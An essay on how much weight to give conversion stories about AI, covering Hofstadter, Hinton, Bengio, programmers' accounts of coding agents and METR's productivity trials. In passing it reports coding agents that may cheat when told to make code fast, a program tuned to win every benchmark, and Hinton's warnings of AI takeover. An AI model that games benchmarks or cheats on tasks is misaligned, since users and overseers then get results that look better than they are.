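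None of these experiments used messages about AI. If the vaccine results apply to AI, a former skeptic will be most persuasive to readers who are still skeptical and identify with the writer. The writer's past will matter less than whether the essay answers the doubters' objections if the Lynas result applies. By that standard, Klein would have done better to explain what his doubters had got wrong than to tell them to question themselves.

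### Why a doubter's "yes" can be better evidence

Whether a conversion story persuades people is a separate question from whether it *should*. The likelihood ratio helps answer the second question. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a doubter and an enthusiast each test the claim that a new AI system can do a certain job well. In this invented example, the doubter would be convinced 30% of the time if the claim were true and 5% if it were false. The enthusiast would be convinced 95% of the time if it were true and 80% if it were false. A "yes" from the doubter then has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.05, or 6, and a "yes" from the enthusiast has a ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2.

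A reader who gives the claim a 20% chance of being true starts with odds of 1 to 4. The doubter's "yes" multiplies those odds by 6, giving 6 to 4, so the reader should then think the claim 60% likely. After the enthusiast's "yes", the reader should think it only 23% likely. The enthusiast is right more often when the system works, but says yes so readily that the answer should barely change the reader's estimate.

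On the same numbers, an enthusiast's "no" is stronger evidence than a doubter's. The enthusiast would be unconvinced 5% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so a "no" should cut the reader's 20% to about 6%. A "no" from the doubter cuts it only to about 16%. By this reasoning, Susan Blackmore's loss of faith in psychic powers is stronger evidence against them than the opinion of someone who always thought they were nonsense.

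A doubter's "yes" has the high ratio only if the doubter would rarely be convinced by something false, which is what the 5% measures. If a doubter tends to give in when all their friends do, the 5% might be 25%, and their "yes" would be no stronger as evidence than the enthusiast's. The thinness of Lynas's earlier belief matters because someone who has read nothing on a subject may be won over by the first competent summary, whichever side wrote it. But he had spent years learning to read scientific papers on climate change, and was harder to fool in 2010 than in 1996.

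The US National Academies reviewed the research in 2016 and concluded that GM crops are as safe as conventionally grown ones. Readers who know this have little to learn about the safety of GM food from the fact that one journalist, Lynas, changed his mind.

### Which conversions readers hear about

The calculation above assumes that the reader picked the doubter before knowing what the doubter would decide, but readers of conversion stories almost never do. They hear from people who converted, because someone who tried a chatbot and still wasn't impressed has much less of a story to tell.

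Suppose that twenty doubters like the one above try the system and judge it independently. If the claim is true, at least one of them will almost certainly be convinced. If it is false, the chance is still 64%. Learning only that at least one doubter was convinced therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which should move a reader from 20% to 28% instead of to 60%. With a hundred doubters, at least one convert is almost certain whether or not the claim is true, so the reader should barely move. Millions of people have tried chatbots, and many of them began as doubters.

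The reader needs to know how many of the hundred changed their minds. Thirty would be strong evidence for the claim and five would be evidence against it, but either number could fill a magazine with sincere, well-written conversion stories. The psychics' websites that Lamont studied likewise quote the clients who stopped doubting and leave out the ones who were unimpressed.

Newspapers also select for conversion stories. In *Science, Dogma, and Mark Lynas*, a post on the Union of Concerned Scientists' blog, Gurian-Sherman (2013) supposed that journalists find it hard to resist a good story about a green activist who has seen the light. Another critic, in GMWatch's *A Rebuttal to Mark Lynas's GMO Reversal*, compared the media's attraction to U-turns to that of moths to a flame. Both critics were annoyed at the coverage Lynas was getting, but the history of his story supports their point.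 He had been saying the same things about GM crops since 2010, and most people noticed only when he added an apology and a claim to have been a founder of the anti-GM movement.

Interested parties can also decide which converts get publicity. Matthews describes emails leaked to the *Guardian* in 2011, in which the European biotech lobby group EuropaBio planned to recruit well-known "ambassadors" for GM crops. It wouldn't pay them directly, because they had to look independent, but it would help them with the media and with speaking slots at conferences. Lynas was on the list, but he and the others denied having been recruited, and he told Gillis that he wouldn't even speak on the same panels as people from the industry. Even if we take him at his word, an industry can still mislead the public about which way informed people are moving by helping only those who convert in its direction, however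 sincere they are.

Stories of conversion in the opposite direction would help readers correct for this, but readers have to look for them. People who favor GM crops share Lynas's speech and have little reason to share an essay by a scientist who came to distrust the crops. Likewise, people who are excited about AI and people who are sick of it tend to share the conversion stories that support their own view.

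### Richard Muller, "converted skeptic"

Just over five months before Lynas spoke at Oxford, the physicist Richard Muller, of the University of California, Berkeley, announced a conversion in the *New York Times*. *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (Muller, 2012) begins, "Call me a converted skeptic." Three years earlier, Muller had found problems in climate studies that, in his mind, "threw doubt on the very existence of global warming". After working intensively with a dozen scientists, he had concluded that the warming was real, and he now added that humans were almost entirely the cause.

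The Christian Science Monitor's *Prominent climate change denier now admits he was wrong* explained why Muller's change of mind was news. Hundreds of climatologists had reached the same conclusion years before, but "the difference now is the source". Muller was a colorful critic of climate science, and much of his project's money came from the Charles Koch Charitable Foundation, whose founder had a history of backing groups that deny climate change.

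People disagreed about what Muller had converted from. The *Monitor*'s headline described him as a denier. Scientific American's *Converted Contrarian Argues Humans "Almost Entirely" to Blame for Climate Change* said he had once doubted the existence of climate change, and *A converted skeptic*, from NCSE, an American group that defends the teaching of science, called him "formerly dismissive". But in 2011 Muller had told the Huffington Post that he was never a climate skeptic, only skeptical in the way a scientist ought to be. He thought he had got the label by pointing out errors in Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*. Critics on both sides of the climate debate later held this statement against him because it contradicted the story of his conversion.

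The two statements are consistent if Muller's doubt was about the quality of the evidence. Physics Today's *Converted skeptic physicist influences New York Times on climate science* discusses his October 2011 *Wall Street Journal* article, which argued that flaws in the surface temperature record had justified skepticism until his team's work addressed them. That doubt is narrower than the word "skeptic" suggests, but it is a good kind for a convert to have had, because Muller could say what was wrong with the record and set up a project that could have shown less warming than everyone thought. Lynas never did anything similar for GM crops.

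The Koch money also makes the result more convincing, whatever Muller used to believe, because the study went against what its funder seemed to want. That is surprising in the same way as a left-leaning newspaper endorsing a Republican.

His past matters more for the other half of his announcement, which was about the cause of the warming. In October 2011 he had written that he couldn't say how much of it was due to humans. Nine months later he said nearly all of it was. He had gone from not knowing to agreeing with most climate scientists, which is ordinary for a physicist who has studied the data. The headline made it sound as though he had spent years believing the opposite.

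## Douglas Hofstadter, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in 2023

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter changed their minds about a subject they had spent their careers on, whereas Richard Muller had come to climate science from outside. Hinton and Bengio had helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI. Hofstadter had written for decades about what makes a mind, and had repeatedly concluded that machines fell short.

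Hofstadter's case is the fullest because he had published his doubts in such detail. He is a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which won a Pulitzer Prize. He argues in that book and a later one that a self arises when a system comes to represent itself, which he calls a "strange loop". He always thought machine minds were possible, since a brain is a physical object too, but he expected them to take hundreds of years.

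### What he had published

In January 2018 Hofstadter published "The Shallowness of Google Translate" in the *Atlantic*. The blog post *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) quotes one of his tests, about a couple who own two of everything: "There's his car and her car, his towels and her towels". In French, the word for "his" or "her" depends on the gender of the thing owned, so a word-for-word translation gives "sa voiture et sa voiture" and loses the distinction between his and hers. A human translator pictures the couple and sees the problem. In a passage reprinted by Paper Republic's *Douglas Hofstadter on Machine Translation*, Hofstadter says he lets the ideas slosh around in his mind before he looks for words in the other language, but he thought Google's program worked only with words.

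*Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), a reply on the linguistics blog Language Log, said Hofstadter's complaint was that the program didn't translate as well as he did. That is a little unfair as a description of his French example, which any bilingual child could translate, but he also compared the program's translations from German and literary Chinese with his own.

In June 2022, Hofstadter turned to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* describes the nonsense questions he and a colleague, David Bender, asked it. When they asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it answered October 13, 2017. It also told them that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" because, he said, GPT-3 had no idea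 that it had no idea. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to that because his record of predictions wasn't impressive.

Hofstadter had missed an ordinary explanation for some of GPT-3's nonsensical answers. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* points out that GPT-3 could reject absurd questions, with a reply such as "yo be real", if the prompt told it to. Without that instruction, it tended to answer them as if they made sense.

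### "I hate it"

On June 29, 2023, a podcast posted *Doug Hofstadter*, an interview by Amy Jo Kim, whose partner had known Hofstadter since 1975. Kim asked which ideas from his famous book mattered most now. He recalled that he had learned to program as a teenager and in the 1960s wrote a program that strung words together at random. Its words meant nothing, he said, because they didn't track anything in the world. ChatGPT's words now tracked the world rather well, despite blunders like a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which fails when *n* = 1 because the result is 4. So he felt he had to grant that its words had meaning. He reasoned that meaning implied ideas, ideas implied thinking, and thinking implied "some degree of consciousness".

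He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down we were. The second step looks the weakest, because the words in a railway timetable also track the trains very well, and nobody concludes from this that the timetable has ideas.

Hofstadter attributes his change of mind to a series of things computers weren't supposed to be able to do, rather than to any one conversation: beating Garry Kasparov at chess, then the best Go players, then translating, answering hard questions in plain language and writing poetry. These came faster and faster. He found it "a very traumatic experience" to have his core beliefs collapse. He thought machines might soon be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. When Kim said that was an interesting thought, he replied, "I think it's terrifying. I hate it." He thought about it almost all the time and was more depressed than he had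 been for years. Part of him thought machines would reach that point in five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea.

Hofstadter was most surprised that signals pass through a language model's network in only one direction, because he had believed that deep thought needs loops. He took this as a sign that he had been naive and that the human mind might be simpler than he had imagined. But the model produces its answer a word or so at a time, and each new word becomes part of the input for the next. Commenters under the LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* raised this at once and argued about how much information such a loop can carry. If it carries enough, GPT-4 is not evidence against Hofstadter's theory, and he may have given up one of his core beliefs too quickly.

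### How new was the fear?

The same post, which brought the interview to a wider audience, says Hofstadter had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. His former student Melanie Mitchell, now at the Santa Fe Institute, describes one occasion in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. In May 2014 Hofstadter told about twenty Google engineers that he was terrified. A music program called EMI had frightened him. At a leading music school, he had asked a pianist to play two mazurkas, one by Chopin and one by EMI, and many of the faculty picked EMI's as the real Chopin. He was afraid that a "bag of tricks" could produce what he valued most in people. If the believers in superhuman AI were right, he said, humanity would be "left in the dust", a phrase he used again with Kim nine years later.

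Hofstadter had already given up an earlier belief about AI. In 1979 he predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess, and Hofstadter told the engineers he had been "dead wrong".

Hofstadter's articles of 2018 and 2022 could still have been honest, since a person can dread that machines will catch up and still find, on checking, that they haven't. But 2023 was less of a reversal than it looked. Lamont's "believer-in-waiting" usually hopes the belief is true, whereas Hofstadter seems to have dreaded it. Dreading a conclusion protects a person from wishful thinking, but fear can also lead people to accept a conclusion too quickly.

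Hofstadter hadn't quite settled his view that summer. Within days of the interview he wrote another *Atlantic* article, after a reader sent him an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) quotes him calling such models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning that it is "a deep mistake" to treat systems that have never experienced anything but text as reliable authorities. His fear that the machines would outgrow us was compatible with his fear that people would trust them too much, but the two pieces sound so different that one LessWrong commenter wondered whether the interview was a deepfake.

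### David Brooks tells the story

On July 13 the columnist David Brooks wrote about Hofstadter's change of mind in the *New York Times*, under the headline "'Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed'". Brooks drew on the podcast and the LessWrong excerpts and also telephoned Hofstadter, which is more checking than most retold conversion stories get.

Hofstadter did say those words, but in a sentence about how it feels to think they are true. He then said he had no way of knowing what he meant by "soon". The headline presented his description of a feeling as a forecast and left out his doubt about the date.

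The story changed as people retold it. A week later, RealClearInvestigations' *Oh the Humanity* (2023) reported that Brooks had "fretted" that humans would soon be eclipsed, in a sentence that didn't mention Hofstadter. Two years after that, an online commenter remembered the column as an opinion piece by Hofstadter. On a science forum, in *Douglas Hofstadter has changed his mind about A.I*, someone Hofstadter had taught almost half a century earlier called the change "shocking", though anyone who had heard him at Google in 2014 would have been less surprised. The former student remembered a professor who was always unenthusiastic about AI and would say it was unlikely ever to do this or that.

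Brooks himself didn't convert, or not for long. In his July 2024 column "Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't", he argued that AI would never replace human intelligence. *Critique of 'Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn't' by David Brooks* criticizes him for naming no ability that anyone could test for.

### Hinton and the copies

Hinton had never doubted neural networks. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed him in 1983, when most researchers were trying to program reasoning into machines by hand. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) remembers him as an "ebullient advocate" of an unfashionable idea. But Hinton had not expected machines to overtake people any time soon. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* quotes his old estimate of "30 to 50 years or even longer".

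Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75. He told an interviewer, "I have suddenly switched my views," a remark that Fortune (2023) reported. Musto, at Fox News, reports that he told NPR AGI might be only five years away. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't noticed because they spoke such good English, and that he hadn't been able to sleep for months.

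Hinton also gave a technical reason. A neural network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the next. Engineers can run thousands of identical copies of a network on different machines and give each copy different text. Each copy calculates how its weights should change, and then all the copies apply the average of those changes, so each learns from text that only the others processed. With two copies, for example, if one calculates that a weight should rise by 0.04 and the other that it should fall by 0.02, both raise it by 0.01.

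People can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another, because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to put what they know into sentences, and in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton calls teaching someone quantum mechanics "a long, painful process". According to Fortune (2023), he told the BBC that copies of an AI model were like 10,000 people who all automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned.

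Hinton had long assumed that making computers more like brains would make them smarter. In the abstract of his lecture later that year, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), he describes computers that exploit the quirks of their own hardware, as brains do. He calls this computation "mortal" because the knowledge dies with the machine, whereas a digital model can start up again on a new one.

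This argument is better evidence than Hinton's sleepless nights, because anyone can check it. It explains well how a chatbot can hold more facts than any person. It doesn't show that a chatbot reasons better than a person, and it doesn't supply a date, because engineers had been training networks on many machines at once for years. Hinton based the date on the progress he had seen. He told the *Times* to compare current systems with those of five years earlier, then "Take the difference and propagate forwards."

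His forecasts have varied since. According to Analytics India Magazine, he shortened his estimate in 2023 from 30–50 years to 5–20, and in a lecture in early 2024 he gave a 50% chance that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years. In April 2025 he said 4 to 19 years, with a good chance of 10 or less. This was almost the same as his 2023 range, which ran from 2028 to 2043, while the new one ran from 2029 to 2044. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* nevertheless calls the 2025 forecast a significant acceleration.

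At a conference in Las Vegas later in 2025, Hinton compared humanity to three-year-olds in charge of the adult who looks after them. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* reports that he suggested developers build "maternal instincts" into AI. By June 2026 Wright was describing him as a "somber sage" who holds out some hope but thinks catastrophe, even extinction, is a real possibility.

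### Bengio on his own reluctance

Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. In August 2023 he published an essay on his website, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had known the arguments about dangerous AI for years, but they didn't feel urgent to him until ChatGPT, and in the essay he tries to explain why. He thinks part of the reason is that researchers want to feel good about their work, and after spending decades on something they believe will help people, they find it hard to consider that it might destroy them.

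Ezra Klein had hinted that doubters doubt because it comforts them. Bengio says this was true of him, and he is in a much better position than Klein to know. Like Guzey, he admits he had a stake, but his was in the belief he has given up.

Bengio's account is candid, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. If the danger turns out to be small, his view before 2023 was right, though he held it for a bad reason. Guilt about his work could also bias him now, just as wanting to feel good about it could have biased him then.

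Of the three, Bengio has done the most to act on his new beliefs. He has chaired the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI safety for governments and came out in a second edition in February 2026. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals.

### How much the three should count

These accounts are better than most conversion stories. Readers can confirm that Hofstadter was a skeptic from what he wrote in 2018 and 2022. Hinton and Bengio know how the systems work. All three also came to conclusions that reflected badly on something they cared about. Hofstadter said the machines made him feel inferior, and Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. This counts in their favor, just as losing friends counts in Mark Lynas's.

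Hinton gave up less than it seems, though. He said he left Google partly because of his age, and the warnings made him far more famous. He also isn't a typical former doubter, because he has believed in neural networks for half a century. Someone with that history will tend to be impressed by a good one, so his praise for GPT-4 is close to an enthusiast's, which should hardly move a reader. His alarm is more informative, because he had good reason to be proud instead.

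Hinton had been too hopeful about the technology before. In 2016 he advised people to stop training as radiologists because he thought AI would soon do the job. Ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists, as Mitchell points out in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). AI had beaten doctors on benchmarks, but the job involves much more than the benchmarks cover.

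The three also did not make up their minds separately, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, as with Klein's visitors. Hofstadter told Kim that he had watched an interview in which Hinton spoke of his regret and compared the new AI to the invention of the wheel. Bengio and Hinton had been colleagues for decades.

Another limitation of expert shock is that it depends as much on the expert's expectations as on the system. Hofstadter formed his expectations in about 1960, when one typing error could ruin a whole program.

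### Mitchell and LeCun

Mitchell was shocked too. In July 2026, she said she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could get AI this far. She had studied under Hofstadter, heard his fears in person and watched the same systems appear, but she concluded that researchers need better experiments.

Mitchell's favorite warning is Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s who answered sums by tapping his hoof. A psychologist found that Hans was reading people's faces, and failed whenever he couldn't see the questioner or the questioner didn't know the answer. Mitchell describes a similar check on an AI that was good at answering questions about scientific diagrams. When researchers removed the diagrams, it could still do the task, because the wording of the questions gave the answers away. She also says chatbots will write a lovely short story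 and then often fail oddly when asked about it.

By this standard, Hofstadter's earlier skepticism was no better founded than his conversion. He judged GPT-3 hollow from a few trick questions, without trying other prompts. A year later he concluded, again without a controlled test, that its successors were on the way to consciousness.

When the host, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, asked Mitchell what would convince her that a system understands, she answered that understanding has many meanings and that one philosopher had counted 25. That may be true, but it makes it hard to see what would change her mind, which is a weakness in her own position. She did grant that an AI had been creative when it solved an old geometry problem by combining two parts of mathematics, but added that solving every problem of that sort wouldn't mean the average person had to fear for their job. A few months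 later, Klein's father had a much bigger shock from AI's mathematics, but Mitchell's point about jobs doesn't depend on how hard the problems are.

LeCun disagrees with his fellow prizewinners mainly about danger. In Wright's account, he argues that researchers understand their models well enough that humanity needn't worry about large, harmful surprises. Wright replies that there have been plenty of surprises. For example, nobody set out to make language models good at guessing what people think, but on classic tests of that ability, GPT-3 got 40% right and GPT-4 got 95%.

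That is a fair answer to the claim that there would be no surprises, but it is weaker evidence that the models understand minds, because the text they learned from may include answers to classic questions. Wright therefore made up his own question. If a teacher humiliates a student in class, what does another student who has a crush on the humiliated student's girlfriend feel? ChatGPT answered Schadenfreude, and Wright writes, "I was convinced". Mitchell would want to see many variations before accepting this.

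LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, and a belief that AI is safe suited his employer. He has long argued that language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence, and he has since left Meta to start a company pursuing a different approach, so he now stands to gain if he is right.

### Hofstadter's letter of 2025

By 2025 Hofstadter sounded more like Mitchell. He had received dozens of emails sharing conversations in which chatbots claimed to be conscious, often with excited talk of recursion. That July, Gary Marcus published one of his replies, which was polite and discouraging, in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* Hofstadter found nothing in the conversations that sounded like "a genuine thinking being", only words "thrown about in a glib fashion", and the more he read, the emptier they seemed. He warned his correspondent about the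 Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot, which is the tendency to see understanding in a program that produces humanlike text.

In the letter, Hofstadter didn't withdraw everything he had told Kim. He didn't discuss whether machines will overtake people, and he was judging only the kind of transcript that excited strangers send him as the author of *I Am a Strange Loop*. But he had changed his test. In 2023 it was enough that a system's words tracked the world, whereas in the letter he wrote that being an "I" is about having experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy and a fear of death. Chatbots had improved since 2023, so by his earlier test he should have been more willing to call them conscious.

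## Programmers who tried the tools, and Matt Shumer's viral essay of February 2026

Programmers can check their impressions of AI more easily than Hofstadter could, because they can test whether a program works. Several programmers who doubted the tools have published their requests and the results, so readers can check too.

### Kenton Varda's library

In January 2025 Kenton Varda, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare, thought language models were "glorified Markov chain generators", programs that pick each word by looking up what usually follows the last few. Then he asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to write a security library. In *Cloudflare’s OAuth provider written by Claude*, duncan quotes Varda as saying he did it "on a lark", expecting terrible code he could laugh at. But Varda wrote that he "was shocked" when the code "actually looked pretty good" and Claude fixed the parts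 that weren't when he told it to.

The library handles OAuth, the standard that lets one website use your account on another without learning your password. A mistake in the library can let strangers into people's accounts. In his notes, which gregorywegory copied into an online discussion, Varda imitates a horrified reader shouting that you can't let a language model write such a library. He then says that two months earlier he would have agreed.

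Readers can check Varda's account because Cloudflare published the code with its commit history, a log of every change that includes the prompts he gave Claude. The prompts show that almost every feature took several rounds of correction. Claude wrote most of the code, but someone who knew what OAuth requires kept telling it what to change, and Cloudflare's engineers then reviewed the result.

*Reviewing Cloudflare's AI coded Workers OAuth Provider* describes a critical flaw, since fixed, in how the library checked web addresses. After a user agrees to share access, an OAuth server sends the user's browser to an address with a secret code attached. The server must check that the address is on the app's approved list, or an attacker can substitute their own address and collect the code. Both Claude and the reviewers missed this well-known mistake. The flaw doesn't refute Varda's story, since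 he had said the code was "not perfect" and Cloudflare was calling the library "very new, prerelease software", but it does show that code can look good to an expert and still be unsafe.

In a comment that Willison (2025) reposted, Varda said the library took a few days and would have taken weeks or perhaps months by hand, but he called it "a pretty ideal use case" because OAuth is a well-known standard with a clear specification. AI helped him most in other people's code, and he generally didn't feel that it saved much time on Cloudflare's Workers Runtime, a codebase he knows very well.

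Other people's retellings tend to leave out these limits. In one, nibzard begins, "Blink, and your entire worldview could shift," and says that Varda set out to prove AI was overrated, though by Varda's own account he was only looking for a laugh.

### Max Woolf's excessive detail

By February 2026 there were so many stories like Varda's that Willison (2026) described a genre of "OK, coding agents got good in November" posts. Coding agents are AI agents that write and test programs. Willison wrote this while recommending *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail* (2026) by Max Woolf, a data scientist in San Francisco.

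In May 2025, Woolf published a post explaining that he didn't use language models often. He thought they answered simple coding questions well, but that agents were unpredictable, expensive and badly overhyped. His doubts were much narrower than Varda's, and unlike most converts, he said in advance what would change his mind. He was open to using agents if they became more dependable.

Woolf changed his view gradually. An earlier Claude model wrote bloated notebooks for him at work. In November an agent added a feature he wanted to one of his programs, though it mixed up rows and columns. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 just before Thanksgiving. Woolf found the timing suspicious, since companies often bury disappointing news before a holiday, but he had no plans and tried the model anyway.

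He started with a job he had done himself in 2021, collecting data about the videos on a YouTube channel, so he could judge the result. Opus's script worked the first time and was sturdier than his own, although it printed his private access key on the screen. "Did I gaslight myself by being an agent skeptic?" he asked.

Woolf then gave Opus harder tasks. For years he had tested new models by asking for a word-cloud program in Rust, a fast but less common programming language, and they had always failed. Opus could write Rust programs that worked. It built a music composer that runs in a text-only terminal, though many mouse clicks landed in the wrong place because Opus couldn't see the screen. It also built a physics simulator that handled more than 10,000 balls, when Woolf had expected a few hundred.

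Woolf then had agents rewrite standard data-science tools to run faster. He reports that the new version of UMAP, a method for turning complicated data into a simple map, ran 9 to 30 times faster than the usual Python version. Agents told to make a program fast may cheat, so he made them check their output against a trusted version's, which is a better precaution than most conversion stories describe.

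His most impressive numbers came from tools he hadn't yet released, so they were the hardest to check. He knew that readers would "call bullshit", so he published a simpler tool, which finds the most similar items in a collection. On a Mac it answered single queries up to five times as fast as numpy, a heavily optimized library that almost every data scientist uses. On Windows and Linux, numpy was still faster. When one of his unreleased programs first lost to a rival, he told Opus to make it win on *all* the benchmarks. Opus did, but tuning a program to win benchmarks makes them a weaker guide to how it performs in ordinary use.

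Woolf argues that code faster than any existing code can't be a copy of something on GitHub. At least, it can't be a copy of the programs it outperformed. It could still combine techniques that people had used elsewhere, but human programmers do that too, and a Markov chain generator would struggle to do so.

When Woolf said on a programmers' forum that the new models were far better than those of a few months earlier, someone replied that they had had no success with Opus, so he must be lying. The reply was rude, but such failures were common. In January 2026, terabytest, who was trying to convert and failing, complained in *Ask HN* that the gap between what people online reported and what they could achieve themselves was "doing my head in", and asked for real evidence that agents worked. facundoolano started a discussion of Woolf's post, *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding,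 in excessive detail*. One programmer there had the opposite complaint, that nearly every model had been writing good Rust for them since very early on.

If models had been good at Rust all along, Woolf's results may have improved partly because he learned to write better prompts. He partly agrees, and suspects that a long file of standing instructions, which Opus drafted at his request and he then added to, may be the main difference between people who get good results and people who don't. But too many people noticed an improvement at the same time for that to be the whole explanation. Karpathy, who went from "slop" to "alien tools" in two months, said in a February 2026 post shared by Willison (2026) that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He credited improvements in the models' quality, persistence and coherence over long tasks. In *Agentic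 test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu, who had also used AI heavily since November, found that agents still do things for which you would immediately fire a person, and responded by running more of them.

### George Hotz gets passed

George Hotz runs tinygrad, a free software project for running neural networks. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, published on November 30, 2026, he listed tasks that AI models now did better than he could. He wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra often writes better small blocks of code than he would, and that Gemini 4 Neon writes better GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. He also wrote that Claude Fable 5.2, directing several copies of another Claude model, built a server that performed better than one he could have built himself, "at least with any sort of time control".

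Hotz also admits he was wrong to expect, earlier in the year, that this kind of AI would level off. He had reasoned that models must be mediocre because they learn from mediocre data. "In retrospect, that was dumb," he writes, because companies would eventually fix the environments in which models practice. His earlier reasoning was also flawed because a model that practices on tasks with checkable answers can keep what works and do better than the examples it started from.

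Hotz's evidence varies in quality. He links to a public leaderboard for short programs and to the kernel code, which he calls "slopkernels". He also gave several models the first week's assignment from a course, and Astra was the only one to pass all the hidden tests, with code a third as long as its competitors'. The server comparison is harder to check because there is no version by Hotz to compare against. His title also overstates the result, since he describes being beaten at only three kinds of programming.

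But he gives up a long-held hope that tinygrad would contain a powerful system for finding fast kernels. He says that system turned out to be "just an LLM".

Hotz always believed that machines would surpass people and doubted only that current methods would get them there. His change of mind is therefore closer to a revised forecast than to a conversion, even though he uses the word "dumb". His blog is called *the singularity is nearer*. At 15 he read Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines surpassing people, became depressed and started cutting school, and he says he has had 22 years to make peace with the idea. His feelings may have changed more than his forecast. He now takes AI safety more seriously and would support a pause if one could happen by magic, but he fears that a real one would concentrate power in the hands of people he trusts less than nature.

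### The developers who thought they were faster

All three accounts rely partly on the programmer's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tested such estimates in 2025 and found them badly wrong.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial with 16 experienced developers. They worked on large, mature projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. One of them, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript. The developers listed tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task.

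When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of early 2025. They earned $150 an hour. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported their own time. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. The researchers divided the average time with AI allowed by the average time without it, adjusting for how hard each task had looked beforehand.

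| | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 with it, and the developer would afterward think it had taken 80. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how AI affected the time.

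In the recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output, which may explain where the time went. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster, though Becker and colleagues couldn't establish that.

Sixteen people is a small group, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The setting also made it hard for AI to help. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers knew them too well to need much help. The paper says its results are consistent with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code. Varda had noticed almost exactly this in his own work, so his sense of when AI helped him holds up well. The developers got the same kind of estimate wrong as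 his guess that the library would have taken weeks or months, though an error of 40 percentage points wouldn't turn a few days into a few months.

METR thought the misjudgment was a more robust finding than the slowdown, which might not hold for other ways of working or for later models. In an article on how it explains its research, METR (2025) says it considered playing down the slowdown and leading with the fact that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI".

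The trial undermines the accounts of converts whose main evidence is that they feel several times more productive. It doesn't cast doubt on the working programs in these stories, such as Woolf's simulator, which handles 10,000 balls however long it took to build.

### What METR found later

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now seemed to cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out a slowdown of up to 9%.

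The results were also unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment was therefore missing the tasks on which AI was likely to help most. The lower pay, now $50 an hour, probably drove people away too.

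METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than its figures showed. That seems right, but some of the evidence is still what developers believe. Developers who refuse to work without AI like it and expect it to help, but those in the first trial also expected it to help. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected people who were sharing the new figures as proof of an 18% productivity gain.

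In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. The typical respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. When asked how much more *valuable* it made their work, the typical answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The two can differ because AI makes it tempting to take on tasks that are quick but not worth much, such as building an attractive interactive dashboard that the project doesn't need.

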